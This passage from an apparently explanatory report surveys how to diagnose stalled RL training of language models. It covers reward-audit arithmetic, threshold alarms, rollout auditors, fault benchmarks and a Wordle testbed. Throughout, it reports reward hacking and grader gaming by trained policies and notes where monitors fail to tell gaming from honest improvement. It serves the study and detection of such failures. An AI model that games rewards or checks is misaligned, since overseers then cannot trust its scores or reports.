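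Abahana's main methodological finding is that averages hide failures on individual prompts. In three of 12 settings, some individual prompts showed the reward-hacking pattern although the average scores never did. With a KL coefficient of 0.03, for example, 12 of 128 comparisons showed it. *LocusRL* reports a similar case in which an average effect near zero hid opposite effects in runs with different seeds. But when scores are noisy, a few prompts will appear to get worse in any run. Abahana also concludes that the failures are concentrated in particular prompts, because 38 of the 64 prompts showed reward hacking more than once. However, about 38 prompts would have done so even if the 127 cases had fallen on prompts at random. Sampling new answers to the suspicious prompts and having the judges score them would distinguish lasting failures from chance results.

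The study also used a logistic regression to predict reward hacking from measurements taken before each transition, such as scores, length, KL divergence and repetition. The model's AUC was 0.821, where 0.5 is guessing. At the reported threshold, the model caught 79% of the reward-hacking cases, but only one warning in six was right because just 6.6% of the test cases were reward hacking.

Even that performance may not carry over to a new run. Abahana split the comparisons at random rather than by prompt or training run, so the predictor was tested on prompts and runs it had been trained on, as the paper acknowledges. The predictor also gave the most weight to a high previous judge score, and a low previous reward raised its predicted risk. Noisy scores tend to move back towards their average, so a high judge score is likely to fall and a low reward to rise whether or not the policy is gaming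 anything. A stronger test would hold out whole runs and prompts. For now, the predictor might help a team choose which rollouts to read first, as Abahana recommends.

### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the checks combine. A team trains a model with GRPO on programming problems, using a pass/fail reward and eight rollouts per prompt. It compares two checkpoints:

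| Measurement | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average training reward | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Public test, 500 problems | 61% | 62% |
| Fresh test, 200 problems | 44% | 44% |
| Rewarded rollouts that reviewers judge wrong | 2% | 19% |

Entropy and KL divergence are steady, and 58% of groups at the later checkpoint have zero variance. The software reported no errors, and the starting model gets the same scores when the team repeats the evaluation.

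The evaluation should be checked first. One point on the public test is five problems. If the later checkpoint solved 30 new problems and lost 25, the 95% interval for the gain is about −2 to +4 points. If ten problems changed in each direction on the fresh test, the interval there is about ±4 points. The model may therefore have improved slightly, but much less than the reward suggests.

Contamination could explain why the public score is much higher than the fresh one, but the fresh problems may also be harder. The gap was already 17 points at the earlier checkpoint, so an old leak doesn't explain why the reward rose or why the fresh score didn't. The team should rely on the fresh problems from now on and collect more of them.

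The reward audit reveals the first definite fault. Removing the wrongly rewarded rollouts gives the real success rate on training prompts:

$$0.42 \times 0.98 \approx 0.412 \qquad\qquad 0.71 \times 0.81 \approx 0.575$$

The real gain is about 0.16, a little over half of the apparent 0.29. If the reviewers read 200 rewarded rollouts from each checkpoint, sampling error alone puts the gain between roughly 0.12 and 0.20. They should also read some of the unrewarded rollouts, since a grader that passes wrong answers may also reject right ones.

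Reward gaming accounts for nearly half of the rise, but the model also solves more of its training problems. Its score on the fresh test hasn't changed, so the policy may have overfitted to those problems, or the fresh test may be too hard to show what it learned. The test on matched new prompts described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

Steady entropy and KL divergence make a collapse unlikely, but they don't rule out a mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine. Before restarting the run, the team should score the saved rollouts with both programs and check whether the probabilities agree closely.

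The 58% of groups with zero variance may mean that few useful prompts are left, but the faulty grader also affects this number. If six of eight rollouts are correct and two game the grader, all eight pass and the group provides no training signal. A sound grader would pass only the six correct ones, and the model would learn from the difference. The grader can also make an impossible prompt look useful, if one rollout games it and the other seven fail. Regrading the saved rollouts with a corrected grader fixes the count without any training. If the share fell to 35%, useful differences had been lost to grading errors. If it stayed near 58%, most of those prompts would provide no training signal at this checkpoint.

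Even then, the team couldn't tell whether the grader or the prompts stopped the model from improving. Changing both and restarting might fix the run without answering the question. To separate the two causes more cleanly, the team could start four branches from the earlier checkpoint, when only 2% of rewarded rollouts were wrong. Each branch would use a different combination of grader (old or repaired) and prompts (old or new, with matched difficulty). All four would load the same optimiser state and train for the same number of updates. Each update should contain the same number of mixed groups, because otherwise a better grader would give its branches more usable data per step.

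Suppose the fresh scores at the end were as follows:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 44% | 45% |
| Repaired grader | 49% | 50% |

Repairing the grader adds five points with either set of prompts, while changing the prompts adds one, so the grader was the main obstacle. If changing only the prompts had given 49% and repairing only the grader had given 45%, the prompts would have been the main obstacle. If only the branch with both changes had improved, the run would have needed both repairs. If all four branches had stayed at 44%, the team would have had to consider the training method, the model's limits or a fault in the fresh test.

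Measuring these differences requires more than 200 test problems. If the test had 1,000 problems and a tenth of them changed outcome between two branches, the interval on the difference between the branches' scores would be about ±2 points. That interval covers only evaluation noise, so the team would also need to repeat the branches with new seeds to see how much their results vary. A team that can run only two branches should keep the old prompts in both and repair the grader in one. It has to fix the grader anyway, and the comparison shows whether that fix is enough.

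### The order applied to a real collapse

One of Verma's postmortems is a harder test because the run, called SW1, had more than one problem. Verma used GRPO to train all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, with a reward of 1 if the code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. Within about 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and outputs shrank to around four tokens. The rollouts for each prompt became identical, and KL divergence from the reference model spiked.

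Verma blamed the clipping limit, which was 0.2 in both directions and so left little room for the probability of unlikely tokens to grow. The next run, SW2, added Clip-Cov and a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Entropy oscillated but held at about 0.28. Verma reports no repeat of either run, but this is reasonable evidence that the two changes together prevented the collapse. The result can't show which change mattered. The postmortem acknowledges this and calls SW2 a bundle of fixes, although another chapter presents the same series of runs as a good example of changing one thing at a time.

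The early stages of the recommended order go quickly here. The exception doesn't apply, because the job hadn't crashed and the postmortem mentions no invalid numbers. Four-token outputs can't repair a software bug, so the failure is clear without a benchmark. Contamination doesn't cause this kind of collapse.

The postmortem doesn't include a reward audit, and one would have been useful. Verma's figure shows the reward climbing before SW1 collapsed, and logs from this environment contain attempts at commands that could have disrupted the sandbox or the tests. Reading the successful rollouts from the climb would show whether the model had fixed the bugs. It might also explain the short outputs. Verma suggests that the model settled on a safe output because it couldn't solve the tasks, but GRPO gets no gradient from a group in which every rollout fails, so the push towards short outputs must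 have come from groups with differing rewards or from a software fault.

The optimiser check would then have revealed the falling entropy and led to something like SW2. Four versions later, SW6 ran stably to step 146 but didn't solve noticeably more bugs. Only about 5% of its rollouts passed any test. If every task had a 5% success rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success. By then Verma had added partial rewards for things like output length and the number of commands. These gave rollouts in the same group different scores but, in Verma's assessment, rewarded activity instead of repairs.

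A team that finished each stage, including its restarts, before starting the next would have followed much the same path as Verma and discovered the shortage of successes several runs late. Sampling the starting model on the 280 tasks requires rollouts but no training, and could have exposed the shortage before SW2. This supports Verma's decision to put the starting success rate first on the checklist. SW2's stability fixes might still have been necessary, but Verma could have started looking for easier tasks, or worked solutions to imitate, before SW3 instead of after SW6.

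## How do automated diagnosis tools work?

The checks in the previous section can take a person days, and most runs log far more numbers than anyone reads. Several tools now automate part of this work. The simplest compare logged numbers with fixed limits. Others give the run's records to an AI agent (a language model that can search files and run programs), which looks for the cause of the stall. Some of these also let the agent change the training setup to test its explanation.

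### Rules with fixed thresholds

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested threshold rules on small networks that PPO trained to solve grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The puzzle gives a reward only at the goal, which an untrained policy rarely reaches. The researchers therefore had Claude Haiku, a language model, write a shaped reward, a program that also gives points for intermediate steps. After a trial run of 500 attempts, their software applied three rules:

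- Gaming: the mean shaped reward is above 0.5, but the success rate is below 20%.
- Weak reward: the mean shaped reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- Plateau: the success rate has improved by less than 5% after more than 1,000 attempts.

Each alarm became a written warning in Haiku's next prompt. Haiku could revise the reward up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 attempts. One version of the reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the policy learned to walk in circles, solving only about 5% of the puzzles. Twenty-five steps earn 0.5, so the gaming rule easily detects this fault.

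With this procedure, the policies solved DoorKey-8×8, a key-and-door puzzle, in 97.6% of attempts, compared with 58.3% for Haiku's first version of the reward and 2.3% with no shaping. However, the alarms may not deserve the credit. Haiku's revision prompt also contained the raw measurements and a standing list of common faults, so the researchers removed parts of it in turn:

| Contents of the revision prompt | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
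|---|---|---|
| Measurements, list of faults and alarms | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Measurements and list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The list of faults clearly helped on KeyCorridor, another puzzle. The further gain from the alarms wasn't statistically significant on either puzzle, with ten seeds each. Generating several rewards and keeping the best, without alarms, did at least as well with the same number of model calls and training attempts.

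Wang and colleagues also removed one rule at a time, with three seeds per setting. Success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% without the gaming rule, which they interpreted as a sign of false alarms. But it fell from 71% to 18% without the plateau rule, which could never have fired in a trial run of 500 attempts. Since success changed by 53 points when an inactive rule was removed, the 29-point rise is weak evidence about the gaming rule.

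The false alarms are much clearer on simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even when the mean reward was about 2,000. The gaming rule fired every time, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the rule with one that compares rewards in the two halves of the trial run, which stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the policies.

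Anyone adapting the gaming rule to a language model would have to choose the success measure with the same care. With a pass/fail reward, the mean reward is the success rate, so the rule can't fire unless an independent check measures success. The 0.5 limit also depends on the scale of the reward. Like Abahana's early-warning model, the rules can only flag a possible problem, and someone still has to check whether it is real.

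### Alerts inside a training library

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the Post-Training Toolkit, an open-source package that Hugging Face built into its TRL library in January 2026. During SFT and RL runs, the toolkit combines measurements from all the GPUs and issues warnings. Its most distinctive measurements are for agents that use tools such as web search.

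For each token, the toolkit calculates the log-ratio $r$ between the policy and the reference model, the quantity that KL divergence averages. It tracks the 95th percentile of $|r|$ separately for tokens that follow a tool call and tokens in text-only exchanges. Tool results can put the model in contexts that are unlikely under the reference model, where a modest change to the policy can produce a very large ratio.

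An overall average would hide a rise in the size of $r$ that occurs only after tool calls. Suppose that 5% of tokens follow a tool call and that the average size of $r$ is 0.02 everywhere. If it rises tenfold on those tokens only, the overall average rises to just 0.029.

The toolkit also reports the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the tokens share influence over the update. For weights $w_i$, the usual formula is

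$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

One hundred tokens with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one token has 50 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size drops to about 8.5. Microsoft treats this measure only as supporting evidence because its value depends on how many tokens the calculation includes.

In a small reproduction with an open-weight model, the largest log-ratios after tool calls grew steadily while the overall loss, reward and entropy stayed stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. This is evidence that tool results cause the growth, but the experiments were short, and Microsoft's article gives no figures for how often the toolkit's warnings are right. The growth can also be harmless, because a policy that has learned to use tools well will differ from the reference model most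 in the text after a tool call. It is more worrying if the held-out score has stopped rising.

### Auditing rollouts

Unlike threshold rules, an AI agent can read the rollouts themselves. *SearchArt* (2026), a technical report from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes an auditor for the RL training of a 27-billion-parameter search agent. Fixed rules set the reward when they could determine whether an answer was correct, and a language-model judge set it otherwise. The auditor searches the rollouts for unreliable judgements and signs of reward gaming.

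The auditor works from a document called the Audit Skill, which contains its criteria, known exploits, decision rules and examples. After each experiment, the system adds newly discovered exploits to the document and tests the new version on three sets of rollouts: exploits it has already dealt with, exploits that people or language models invented for the test, and normal rollouts. It keeps the new version only if it

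- catches at least 95% of the gaming cases,
- wrongly flags fewer than 5% of the normal ones,
- has an average F1 score above 90%, and
- does no more than one percentage point worse than the last stable version.

These are conditions for accepting an update, not results from live training. Every rollout in the test is already labeled, so the correct answers are known. But the test includes only exploits that somebody has already found or imagined, so passing is only weak evidence that the update can handle a new kind. Checking against old exploits is still valuable because revised instructions can easily fix one problem and bring back another.

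A companion tool compares successful and failed rollouts by their tool calls, repetition and length. The comparison showed that many rollouts that ran out of space contained repeated, unproductive searches, and that search service failures were not the main reason. The team added a penalty for redundant tool use. The comparison alone doesn't show that excessive searching caused the failures, because a model that can't find an answer will also keep searching.

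### From a failed run to a line of code

Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking training software, looks for a different kind of fault. Its reference checks, described earlier, show that something is wrong. An agent then narrows the search from the whole run to one GPU and phase of training, then to one component, one operation and finally one line of code. At each level, the agent chooses the least demanding test that could rule out its current explanation. To confirm the cause or the fix, it reruns the failed job with one change.

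In one case, a job on eight machines ran out of memory on its first backward pass, the stage that computes the gradient. The logs showed a single request for hundreds of gigabytes but not which operation had made it. A smaller check reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. The agent then read the code and derived a formula for the memory that one attention operation would need, and the formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly. Finding the cause took about half an hour on one machine.

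Other faults let the run continue but stop it from learning. In one SFT setup, Wen and colleagues found that 92% of the sampled weights that an update should have changed stayed the same, although the loss looked normal. The software stored the weights in bf16, a compact number format, and the learning rate was 0.000005. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of about 0.000005 is lost in rounding.

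For layers where rounding makes an exact match impossible, Plumbline compares the gradient $g$ with the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a trusted implementation:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

A layer fails if $s$ is more than four times the larger of two measured noise levels, one from repeating the same run and one from using lower numerical precision. In steps with no known fault, the error never exceeded 3.44 times the noise. Faulty steps that failed the check had errors of at least 4.35 times the noise, but this excludes any faults too small to fail.

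Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 traced the problem to the code itself. A person approved the agent's plan, decided on critical changes such as reruns outside the plan, and confirmed each problem after a second agent had reconstructed the finding from the raw records. Wen and colleagues did not plant these 61 faults, so they had no known causes to check the diagnoses against. But the diagnoses are more convincing than ones based on logs alone, because the references don't come from the code under test and the reruns test the explanation directly.

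### Tracing stagnation through months of records

When a training run lasts for months, a team may be unable to repeat it even once. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes how agents helped diagnose problems while the team pretrained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 11.8 trillion tokens. The search for causes is similar in pretraining, although there is no reward to game. The team put internal measurements, settings, code changes and checkpoint scores into one searchable store.

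The main case concerns how evenly the router spread tokens among the experts. The usual measure, MaxVio, is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average load. In the second of two pilot runs, agents noticed severe imbalance in layers 15 and 18, although the figure for the whole model looked normal. They searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings, and narrowed the cause to a change in the penalty for uneven loads and its interaction with the optimiser.

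The team then cut the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.0001, lowered the learning rate from 0.0027 to 0.0005 and gave the router a different optimiser. For the main run, it also changed how the software calculated the penalty and which parameters were subject to weight decay. After 3 trillion tokens, MaxVio in layer 15 was about 5, meaning the busiest expert received about 6 times the average load. In the pilot, MaxVio was more than 14, meaning the busiest expert received more than 15 times the average load. According to the report, the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

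The improvement was also temporary. Between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, the imbalance in layer 15 rose sharply while gains in the evaluation scores shrank, then both levelled off. The report suggests a possible link between the imbalance and the stagnation, but its later measurements cast doubt on whether the stagnation was entirely real. The team gave checkpoints from 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens the same short SFT. Average scores after SFT rose from 65.3 to 66.8 across these checkpoints, although scores before SFT had stayed near 61. The team did not repeat the SFT runs with other seeds, so small differences are uncertain, but the agents may have been explaining a plateau that was partly caused by the evaluation.

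The report has firmer evidence for its diagnoses of bad training data. When asked for a dinner recommendation, one pilot model produced a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. Agents wrote a detector for this pattern, searched all 1,053 data subsets and found many such questions in a synthetic question-and-answer collection. The shared template is direct evidence of where the behaviour came from. People decided which suspicious subsets to investigate first and whether to approve each fix.

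In about a month, the team resolved five problems that spanned data, software and settings. The team estimates from experience that such problems can take months without the shared store, but it didn't run a comparison.

### Testing an explanation with an experiment

A run's records can suggest a cause, but they usually fit several explanations. For example, if the reward falls while the gradients grow, the large gradients may have damaged the policy, or another fault may have caused both. An agent that already knows the outcome can nearly always find an explanation that fits, whereas a prediction made before an experiment can turn out to be wrong. Comparing two runs that differ in only one way also leaves fewer possible explanations.

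*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs RL setups for simulated control tasks, choosing what the policy observes, the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings. When a policy fails, a language model proposes a cause and a rival explanation, chooses a change to make, and predicts its effect. It also specifies a result that would count against its explanation.

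Suppose a robot hand touches an object but rarely carries it to the target. If the reward encourages touching without holding, a different reward should make the hand hold on for longer. If the observations make it hard to learn where the target is, better observations should produce more movement towards it. Measuring holding time and movement towards the target can distinguish these explanations even if neither change completes the task.

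To test a change, the system trains the original and changed versions with the same seeds and amount of training, and keeps everything else fixed. Before interpreting the result, it checks that the change took effect. It then stores the result with the test conditions, so that if a component fails with one learning algorithm, the system can try it with another.

One such test contradicted the system's prediction. Policies for a simulated hand could reach and lift a ball but did not reliably carry it to a target. After comparing successful and failed attempts, the system suggested that simpler observations would help and removed seven of the 111 input features. The hand then carried the ball successfully in 38.4% of attempts, compared with 60.1% with the original features. If the system had only read the records, it would probably have used its plausible explanation in the next design without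 testing it.

The result doesn't prove that the seven features helped, though. Each version had only three seeds, and in the previous round the standard deviation of the success rate between seeds was about 51 points, so a 22-point difference could easily be chance. The next round changed the algorithm's settings, and success rose to 90.9% with the simpler observations and 97.1% with the original ones. This suggests the settings were probably a much bigger obstacle than the observations.

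Jin and colleagues' rule for accepting a prediction is also lenient. It counts a prediction as supported if there are at least two pairs of seeds and both the average effect and a majority of the pairs go in the predicted direction. A prediction about a change that has no effect would still pass about 25% of the time with two pairs and 42% with three, assuming the differences between runs are normally distributed. A controlled comparison is a better kind of evidence than a reading of the logs, but it needs enough repetitions to be strong.

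Those repetitions use a lot of compute, since testing one change with three seeds per version takes six training runs. The whole search for the hand task used 408 million training steps, equivalent to about 82 full-length runs of 5 million steps. Two rival automated systems used 110 million and 55 million steps on the task, but neither produced a policy that ever succeeded. A search on this scale would be infeasible for a language model whose training run takes thousands of GPU-hours.

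It is also unclear how much of FARL's success comes from diagnosis. Jin and colleagues ran a version without detailed evidence or memory of past experiments, and its policies failed at all three tasks tested. On one task, a simulated four-legged walker, that version's search used 8.5 million training steps, compared with about 1,826 million for the full system. A search that small might have failed even with good diagnosis.

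### Which causes the tools can detect

The tools cover different causes, and few of the tests used faults whose true cause was known independently.

| Tool | Causes it can detect | Was the true cause known independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules (Wang and colleagues) | Reward gaming, or a reward too weak to learn from | No planted faults; reading the reward code confirmed some |
| Post-Training Toolkit (Microsoft) | Optimisation instability, especially after tool calls | No, but restricting tool outputs suppressed the signal |
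| Rollout auditor (*SearchArt*) | Reward gaming and judge errors | Yes in its test set, no in live training |
| Plumbline (Wen and colleagues) | Optimisation faults that come from software, and wrongly prepared data | Not in advance; trusted references and reruns confirmed the causes |
| Searchable records (*No Second Run*) | Optimisation instability and bad training data | No for load imbalance; matching text supported the data diagnoses |
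| FARL (Jin and colleagues) | Faulty rewards, poor optimisation settings and too little useful experience | No; it tested predictions instead |

None of these tools checks whether the evaluation is contaminated. FARL, for instance, judges every comparison with an evaluator that people supply at the start, so a flaw in that evaluator would distort all of FARL's conclusions. The agents in *No Second Run* had most of what a contamination check requires, since they could search 1,053 data subsets for test items the same way they searched for a strange multiple-choice question.

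## How reliable is automated diagnosis?

Automated diagnosis involves detecting that a run has a fault, identifying the cause, and choosing a repair that works. A tool can do one of these without the others. Almost any monitor will detect a reward that drops to zero, but several causes can produce that drop, and knowing the right one doesn't guarantee a repair that helps. Measuring all three abilities requires training runs with known faults.

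### A benchmark with planted faults

RFT-FaultBench, a collection of training runs that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, is the closest thing to a benchmark of stalled runs with known causes. They trained a model by RL on an arithmetic-style reasoning task and planted one of 16 kinds of fault in each of 768 runs. The fault is obvious in 320 of these and subtle in 448, and another 11 runs are healthy.

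Zhang and colleagues kept a faulty run only if the fault left its expected traces in the measurements, so the benchmark excludes faults that leave every graph looking normal. The runs are also short, averaging 20 steps for obvious faults and 36 for subtle ones, so a collapse like the one at step 280 in the VeXact comparison could not appear in them.

The tool RFT-FM learns the normal range of the reward, KL divergence, entropy, returns and output length from healthy runs. It combines a new run's departures from those ranges into a severity score and raises an alarm when the score is high. Its F1 for detecting faults was 88% on obvious faults and 74% on subtle ones. Both are lower than the F1 of at least 98% that a tool would get by flagging every run, because the benchmark has only 11 healthy runs.

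RFT-FM detected 79% of the obvious faults and 59% of the subtle ones. Its precision of 99.6% is less informative, because the test included only 11 healthy runs. It raised a false alarm on one of them, a rate of 9% with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 41%. Without healthy examples for comparison, the tool detected only 12% of the obvious faults. This matters for a team starting on a new kind of task, which would have few such examples for its first run.

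RFT-FM identified the correct fault type, out of 16, for about 86% of the obvious faults but only 39% of the subtle ones. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. This test evidently included runs that the detector had missed, because RFT-FM correctly identified more of the obvious faults than it had detected. In practice, it would have to both detect a fault and identify its type. If the two were independent, it would do both for only about 23% of the subtle faults.

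For the repair test, the language model Qwen-Plus received the diagnosis and changed the training configuration. Zhang and colleagues then reran the training and recalculated the severity score.

| Kind of fault | Obvious faults noticed | Subtle faults noticed | Severity fell after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 82% | 63% | 40% |
| Degenerate outputs | 76% | 61% | 60% |
| Optimisation | 100% | 64% | 27% |
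| Credit assignment | 48% | 57% | 27% |
| Tools or environment | 88% | 48% | 73% |

The tool detected every obvious optimisation fault, but its repairs reduced the severity in only about a quarter of cases. Across all kinds of fault, repairs reduced the severity in 46% of cases, but in the median case it rose by about 6%.

Even the 46% may not reflect successful repairs. Severity varies from run to run, so a repair that did nothing would still appear to lower it about half the time. The published percentages are consistent with 80 repair attempts, 15 of them on tool or environment faults. If those 15 repairs had no effect, 11 or more would still appear successful about 6% of the time, so the 73% in the table is only weak evidence that they worked. Rerunning the faulty configurations unchanged would have shown how often severity falls without a repair. The severity score is also limited because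 it measures how unusual the training looks, and a run can look normal again without the model learning anything.

### Why one fault per run is too easy

Each faulty run in RFT-FaultBench has one planted fault, and the tool gives one diagnosis. Real stalls often have several causes, as Verma's bug-fixing runs did, and a single diagnosis can then identify only part of the problem.

Two faults together may also look unlike either one alone. Suppose reward gaming raises the average reward by 0.2, while damage to the policy lowers it by 0.2 because the policy solves fewer problems legitimately. The reward then stays flat, which looks more like a shortage of useful prompts than like either fault. The 16 fault types can form 120 pairs, and training a classifier only on single faults gives it no examples of these pairs.

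Naming two faults in the same run would be harder than naming one, even if the faults didn't disguise each other. If its errors were independent, a tool that correctly names each obvious fault 86% of the time would name both about 74% of the time. For subtle faults, each of which it names correctly 39% of the time, it would name both only about 15% of the time.

Repairs are also harder to judge when a run has more than one fault. If a faulty grader and a shortage of suitable prompts are each enough to stop learning, fixing only the grader won't restart it. A correct diagnosis of the grader would then count as wrong if it were scored by whether the run recovered. The team might undo a necessary fix and look elsewhere.

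### When most alarms are false

A benchmark made up almost entirely of faulty runs also gives little evidence of how many false alarms a tool would raise in practice. Abahana's early-warning model for reward hacking had a precision of about 17% and a recall of 79%, on data where 6.6% of cases were positive. In 1,000 such cases, the model would catch about 52 of the 66 positives, but about 254 of its roughly 306 alarms, or five in six, would be false.

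These numbers imply a false alarm on about 27% of the negative cases. If a share $\pi$ of cases are faulty, the tool catches a share $r$ of the faults, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the healthy cases, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same tool, with $r$ at 79% and $f$ at 27%, can therefore be nearly useless or quite useful depending on where a team applies it:

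| Cases that are faulty | Alarms that are right | Unflagged cases that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 6.6% | 17% | 2% |
| 30% | 56% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 22% |

An alarm is more likely to be correct when a team already has good reason to suspect a fault, for instance because the held-out score has stopped rising. But a run that the tool doesn't flag is then also more likely to be faulty. If half of the suspected runs are faulty, so are more than a fifth of those the tool leaves unflagged. Neither an alarm nor the lack of one is reliable enough to justify stopping or clearing a run without further checks.

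Continuous monitoring adds to the problem because each check can raise a false alarm. If a healthy run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 30 checks, the chance of at least one is about 26%. A tool that can stop a run automatically therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that only picks rollouts for people to read.

The most likely diagnosis also depends on how common each fault is. Suppose a pattern appears in 80% of runs with fault A and 20% of runs with fault B. If the two faults are equally common, A accounts for 80% of the runs with that pattern. If B is ten times as common, A accounts for only 29%. RFT-FaultBench has about the same number of runs for every fault type, but faults in real projects aren't equally common. Verma, for example, concludes that the RL algorithm is almost never to blame. That is one practitioner's experience, and other teams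 may see a different mix of faults, so a tool tuned on equal numbers of each fault would need adjusting for each team.

### Telling gaming from harmless change

Some false alarms happen because a monitor can detect that the policy has changed but not whether the change is bad. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the LessWrong forum, tested this problem on a small scale by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, to play the word-guessing game Wordle with a list of 156 words. With so few possible guesses, the exact probability of every action was easy to calculate.

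The experiment used logged games from one well-behaved policy to estimate how other policies would score. This method gives more weight to logged games that the other policy would be more likely to play. If the two policies differ too much, a few games get nearly all the weight and the effective sample size falls sharply. The experimenter wanted to know whether this drop could reveal reward gaming.

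Every gaming policy tested this way had an effective sample size of 0.00 as a share of the logged games. But the best of the honestly improved policies had only 0.03, which was also below the threshold for a reliable estimate. The experimenter then compared gaming policies with a harmless one whose weights were equally uneven, and none of the six diagnostics met a standard, set in advance, for being specific to gaming.

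Another measure looked more promising: the share of a policy's actions that the logging policy would have taken only at its minimum exploration rate. It was at most 0.05 for harmless policies, 0.12 for one that had simply become bad, and 0.15 to 0.16 for the gaming policies. But the gap between the bad policy and the gaming policies is small, and the study used a single seed. It also didn't test a gaming policy that kept to familiar actions, and this measure would probably miss one.

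The gaming policies were trained to imitate a scripted player, because seven attempts to produce gaming through RL had failed. The logs of a policy that learned to game during RL might look different. Still, the honest improver departed far from its past behaviour, so a large departure doesn't necessarily indicate gaming. Success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish gaming from honest improvement either. The strongest gaming policy solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from, but it took longer to solve them, and its score on a measure that rewards speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

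### Bugs from real research

OpenAI-Proof Q&A tested OpenAI's models on problems that had held up the company's own researchers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a review found that some of the problems were unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret. OpenAI now uses other tests, and earlier scores on this one are a poor guide to how well models diagnose faults.

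One newer test contains 41 real bugs from internal research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of 41, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 88%. Six of the tasks require the model to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a bad training environment without being told what to look for, which is close to what an auditor of a suspicious run has to do.

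This is the best evidence that a current model can find the causes of faults in real research code. It is weaker evidence about stalled training runs, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the bugs caused a stall or give separate scores for finding and fixing them. The tasks all come from known problems, so the score doesn't show how often the model would report a bug in a healthy experiment. The tasks also exclude any fault that OpenAI's researchers never explained. OpenAI chose the bugs and ran the test itself. It says the score is still below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement.

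### Is the model or the task at fault?

A coding agent may fail a task because it made a mistake or because the task has a vague description, an unreliable test or a broken environment. Both kinds of failure produce a low reward in RL, so telling them apart matters for diagnosing a stall. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) describes AutoTriage, which uses a language model to investigate failures on a software engineering benchmark. In some setups the model could only read the text of the attempt, while in others it could inspect the files or run code and tests in a sandbox.

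They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.929. The best of nine AutoTriage setups, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached 0.833. If there were only two labels and every rater blamed the task in 20% of cases, chance agreement would be 68%, and the two kappas would correspond to observed agreement of about 98% and 95%.

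GPT-5.2 Codex is several releases older than GPT-6 Astra, so a current model might do better. A high kappa shows that a model agrees with people, but they could both be wrong, since computing kappa doesn't involve repairing the task and running it again. Running code helped some models more than others.

The weaker models' errors matter most for a stalled run. Hu and colleagues found that these models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task and to produce plausible defences of the agent. A team that removed every task such a model labelled defective would lose valid problems that the model in training can't yet solve, including some it most needs to practise on. The average reward on the remaining tasks would rise without any learning.

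### Finding the bad step in a transcript

Much of the research on automated diagnosis concerns agents that fail a single task, such as processing a refund. The diagnosing model reads a transcript of the attempt and looks for the step where the agent went wrong. These studies are only indirect evidence about training runs, but they test the three abilities more carefully than most studies of training do.

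Zhu and Pu (2026) show in *TelemetrySuffBench* that models can detect a fault from records that contain too little information to locate it. They planted faults in simulated workflows and gave five frontier models different amounts of the record. With the full record, the models found the exact step where the fault began in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With reduced records modelled on common logging standards, they still detected faults with an F1 of at least 99.5%, but found the right step at most 0.5% of the time. The reduced records included the final status, which showed that the workflow had failed, but not the decision that caused the failure.

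Zhu and Pu also built pairs of cases with different causes but identical visible records, so the only justified answer is that the cause is uncertain. Telling the models to name a cause only when the evidence supported it reduced unjustified answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three of the five models. The other two still named a single cause every time. A model asked to diagnose a stall from a reward curve and a few averages may also name a cause that the evidence doesn't support.

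Tests on planted faults can also overstate accuracy. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and characters in each step of a transcript. On 6,257 failures with planted faults, it found the exact step 90.86% of the time, and got the responsible agent, the step and the type of error all correct 77.47% of the time. On 218 natural failures, it found the step 27.06% of the time.

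Differences other than planting also affect this comparison. The transcripts with planted faults have about six candidate steps each, while the natural ones have about 27, so a guess is much less likely to be right on the natural ones. The classifier also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. Even so, the drop is a good reason not to assume that 86% accuracy on obvious planted training faults would carry over to real ones.

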